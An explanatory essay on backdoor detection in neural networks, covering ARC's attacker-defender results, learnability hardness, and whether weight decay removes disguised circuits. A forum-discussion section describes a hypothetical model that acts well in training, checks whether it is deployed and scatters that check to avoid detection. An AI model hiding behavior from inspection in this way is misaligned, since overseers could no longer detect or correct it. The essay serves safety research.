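*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies when a defender can detect a hidden change to a function. An attacker chooses a function f, and a trigger input is then chosen at random. The attacker writes an altered function that differs from f on the trigger but on almost no other inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which. The defender sees the function's complete description, which for a network would include all its weights.

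A defender with unlimited computing power nearly always wins if the share of altered inputs is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension of the function class. The VC dimension determines how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. To win, the defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's outputs and takes a majority vote. The samples will usually miss the altered inputs, so the vote gives the original function's output.

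Whether an efficient defender can detect a change to a function depends on the class of functions. Under cryptographic assumptions, polynomial-size circuits can be changed in ways that no efficient defender can detect noticeably better than by guessing. For small decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests, a defender can detect changes in the time it takes to evaluate one tree, provided the inputs are uniformly distributed. It is unclear whether small-norm networks are more like circuits or decision trees in this respect.

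### Hard functions in ordinary weights

One way to show that small-norm networks are defensible would be to show that they are easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class has an efficient defender. But *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) makes this approach look unpromising.

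Earlier work showed that learning even two-layer networks is hard in the worst case, but it allowed arbitrary weights, which left open whether the hard cases needed unusual ones. Daniely and Vardi draw the weights from standard random distributions, such as the normal distribution. They prove, under a complexity assumption, that no efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks for every distribution of inputs. Any property of the weights that makes networks easy to learn must therefore be rare among such random networks.

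Ordinary-looking weights can therefore compute functions that are hard to learn. But a learner sees only examples of inputs and outputs, while someone inspecting a network also has its weights, so a function can be hard to learn without the weights being obfuscated. Christiano and colleagues show that some function classes have an efficient defender even though no efficient algorithm can learn them.

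The hardness result applies to every learning algorithm, including gradient descent, so it also limits what training can reach. If a function is this hard to learn from examples, training on examples won't reliably find it, even though weights that compute it exist. The result doesn't rule out an obfuscated encoding of an easy function, because training only has to learn the function, and the data don't determine how the weights encode it.

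Someone who sets the weights deliberately isn't limited to weights that training would find. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant hidden behavior that no efficient inspection of the weights will detect. Whether ordinary training would produce or keep anything similar depends partly on weight decay.

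### When weight decay removes a disguise

A disguise that adds D to the sum of squared weights adds λD/2 to the penalized loss. It can remain at an exact minimum only if it lowers the training loss by at least that much. For example, a mechanism of 20 AND gates adds 60 to the sum of squares, which gives a penalty of 0.015 when λ = 0.0005. If the mechanism lowers the loss by 3 on the examples where it acts, it has to act on at least 0.5% of the training examples to remain. A mechanism that never acts during training doesn't lower the training loss, so it can't remain at an exact minimum.

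In plain gradient descent, the weights of such an idle mechanism decay at the same rate whatever the mechanism's size, but Adam's noisy steps can keep them from reaching zero.

Weight decay penalizes the disguise less if the disguise shares weights with useful computation. If the network also needs 19 of the 20 gates for other work, removing the disguise reduces the sum of squares by only 3, and the penalty falls to 0.00075. If all 20 gates are shared, weight decay has nothing to remove. Superposition and the bias toward shared neurons both make such overlap more likely.

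Training can also get stuck with an encoding that has a larger norm than necessary. Suppose a homogeneous network with L layers computes a function through a disguised circuit with a sum of squares of 140, and a separate plain circuit for the same function would need only 100. If the network has spare neurons, the plain circuit could gradually take over. When it supplies a share t of the output and the disguised circuit supplies the rest, the function stays the same, and so does the training loss. But the smallest sum of squares is

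140(1 − t)^(2/L) + 100t^(2/L),

since multiplying a circuit's output by t multiplies its smallest sum of squares by t^(2/L).

| Layers | At the start | Highest point | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 | 140 | 100 |
| 4 | 140 | 172 | 100 |
| 10 | 140 | 210 | 100 |

The sum of squared weights falls steadily as the plain circuit replaces the disguised one in a two-layer network, so weight decay favors every step of the change. With more layers, the sum rises first, so weight decay itself creates a barrier to the change. It shrinks the plain circuit back toward zero as long as that circuit supplies only a tiny share of the output.

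With four layers and λ = 0.0005, the barrier raises the penalized loss by only 0.008. Gradient noise might carry the network over it, and a path that reuses parts of the disguised circuit might avoid it. Networks trained on modular addition did replace memorization with a more efficient circuit, but that changed the function they computed, whereas replacing an obfuscated circuit with its plain version would not.

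### Scattered deployment checks

The comments on the online post *Training Trace Priors* discuss whether weight decay could remove hidden behavior. The post describes a hypothetical model that behaves well in training but checks whether it has been deployed and, if so, pursues other goals. The parts of the model that produce the bad behavior would stay idle throughout training. The author proposes recording the outputs of each gate in a circuit during training and penalizing gates whose output rarely changes. In the author's preferred version, every gate must output 0 and 1 at least a certain number of times each.

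One commenter suggested weight decay as a simpler solution, because weights that don't help with the training task would shrink to zero. The author replied that a model could avoid this by giving every weight some role. For example, the deployment check could happen in a different part of the network on each input, so that no part was always idle. The commenter objected that weight decay would also penalize the weights that choose where the check happens, and asked what in training would create such an elaborate arrangement.

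The author answered that such obfuscation could arise without any attempt to hide. Suppose a network learns to act as an interpreter, with repeated units that each carry out one line of an internal program. If the program contains loops, the input determines how many times they repeat, and therefore which unit carries out any later line. The location of a deployment check would then vary with the input as a side effect.

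The pressure calculation supports part of each position. The interpreter's weights help with the training task, so weight decay won't remove them. But the network also has to store the program line containing the check. If that line has its own weights and never affects the output in training, those weights should decay, wherever the network runs the line. The check survives most easily if it shares all its weights with something useful. The commenter was more worried about a similar case, in which a deceptive circuit improves performance on the task and training can't find a nearby alternative that does as well without being deceptive.

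In the same discussion, another participant described a disguise in which two mirrored halves of a network keep every neuron active exactly half the time. The author thought this would be easy to penalize because it doubles the size of the circuit, but worried that less explicit versions might need only a few extra gates. By the earlier estimate, five extra AND gates would add less than 0.004 to the penalized loss. An exact minimum would still exclude them if they were useless, but even a very small benefit in training would outweigh that penalty.

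Hidden behavior may not need machinery that sits idle during training. One participant imagined a model trained only on sums of two single digits in ascending order, such as 3 + 7. If it then correctly answers 10 + 2, its behavior is new, but it may be using the same algorithm it used in training. Bad behavior on unfamiliar inputs could likewise come from machinery that was active throughout training, in which case weight decay and the proposed penalty would have no idle machinery to remove.

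The proposed penalty could even make networks harder to read. The post acknowledges that if a model needs specialized parts for rare inputs, strong pressure to perform well might lead it to scramble its computation so that every gate looks frequently active. Penalizing only extremely rare activity, as the author prefers, reduces this risk.

### ARC's view of trained networks

ARC considers it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions, but "much more plausible" that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, since most of them remain largely unreadable despite researchers' efforts. That informal sense corresponds to a tangled encoding, so ARC's argument doesn't make a cryptographic disguise any more likely, but it does mean that hidden behavior could go unnoticed in practice without one.

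ARC is also cautious about relying on regularization, meaning any preference for simpler or more typical models. In the game between attacker and defender, regularization works because the altered function is strange and a newly trained model tends to be more normal. But a model that behaves well in training only to act differently later may be following a deep, general strategy that many regularizers might favor. Retraining from scratch could then produce the same problem.

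Watching training may help more than inspecting the finished weights. In ARC's theoretical construction, the attacker holds a secret key, and a defender who had it could easily recognize the altered function. Developers can record every step of training, and that record might contain information that is infeasible to recover from the weights alone.

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a reason to think that an explanation could be found this way. If an explanation needs no more parameters than the model, a random search for the explanation should take no longer than a random search for the model. If training improves the model in small steps, each step might need only a similarly small change to the explanation. ARC acknowledges that explanations are sometimes larger than the thing they explain, as in the Game of Life. It also says it had neither a strong argument that this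 works in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) still describes this as a bet. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. In the comments, he adds that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.
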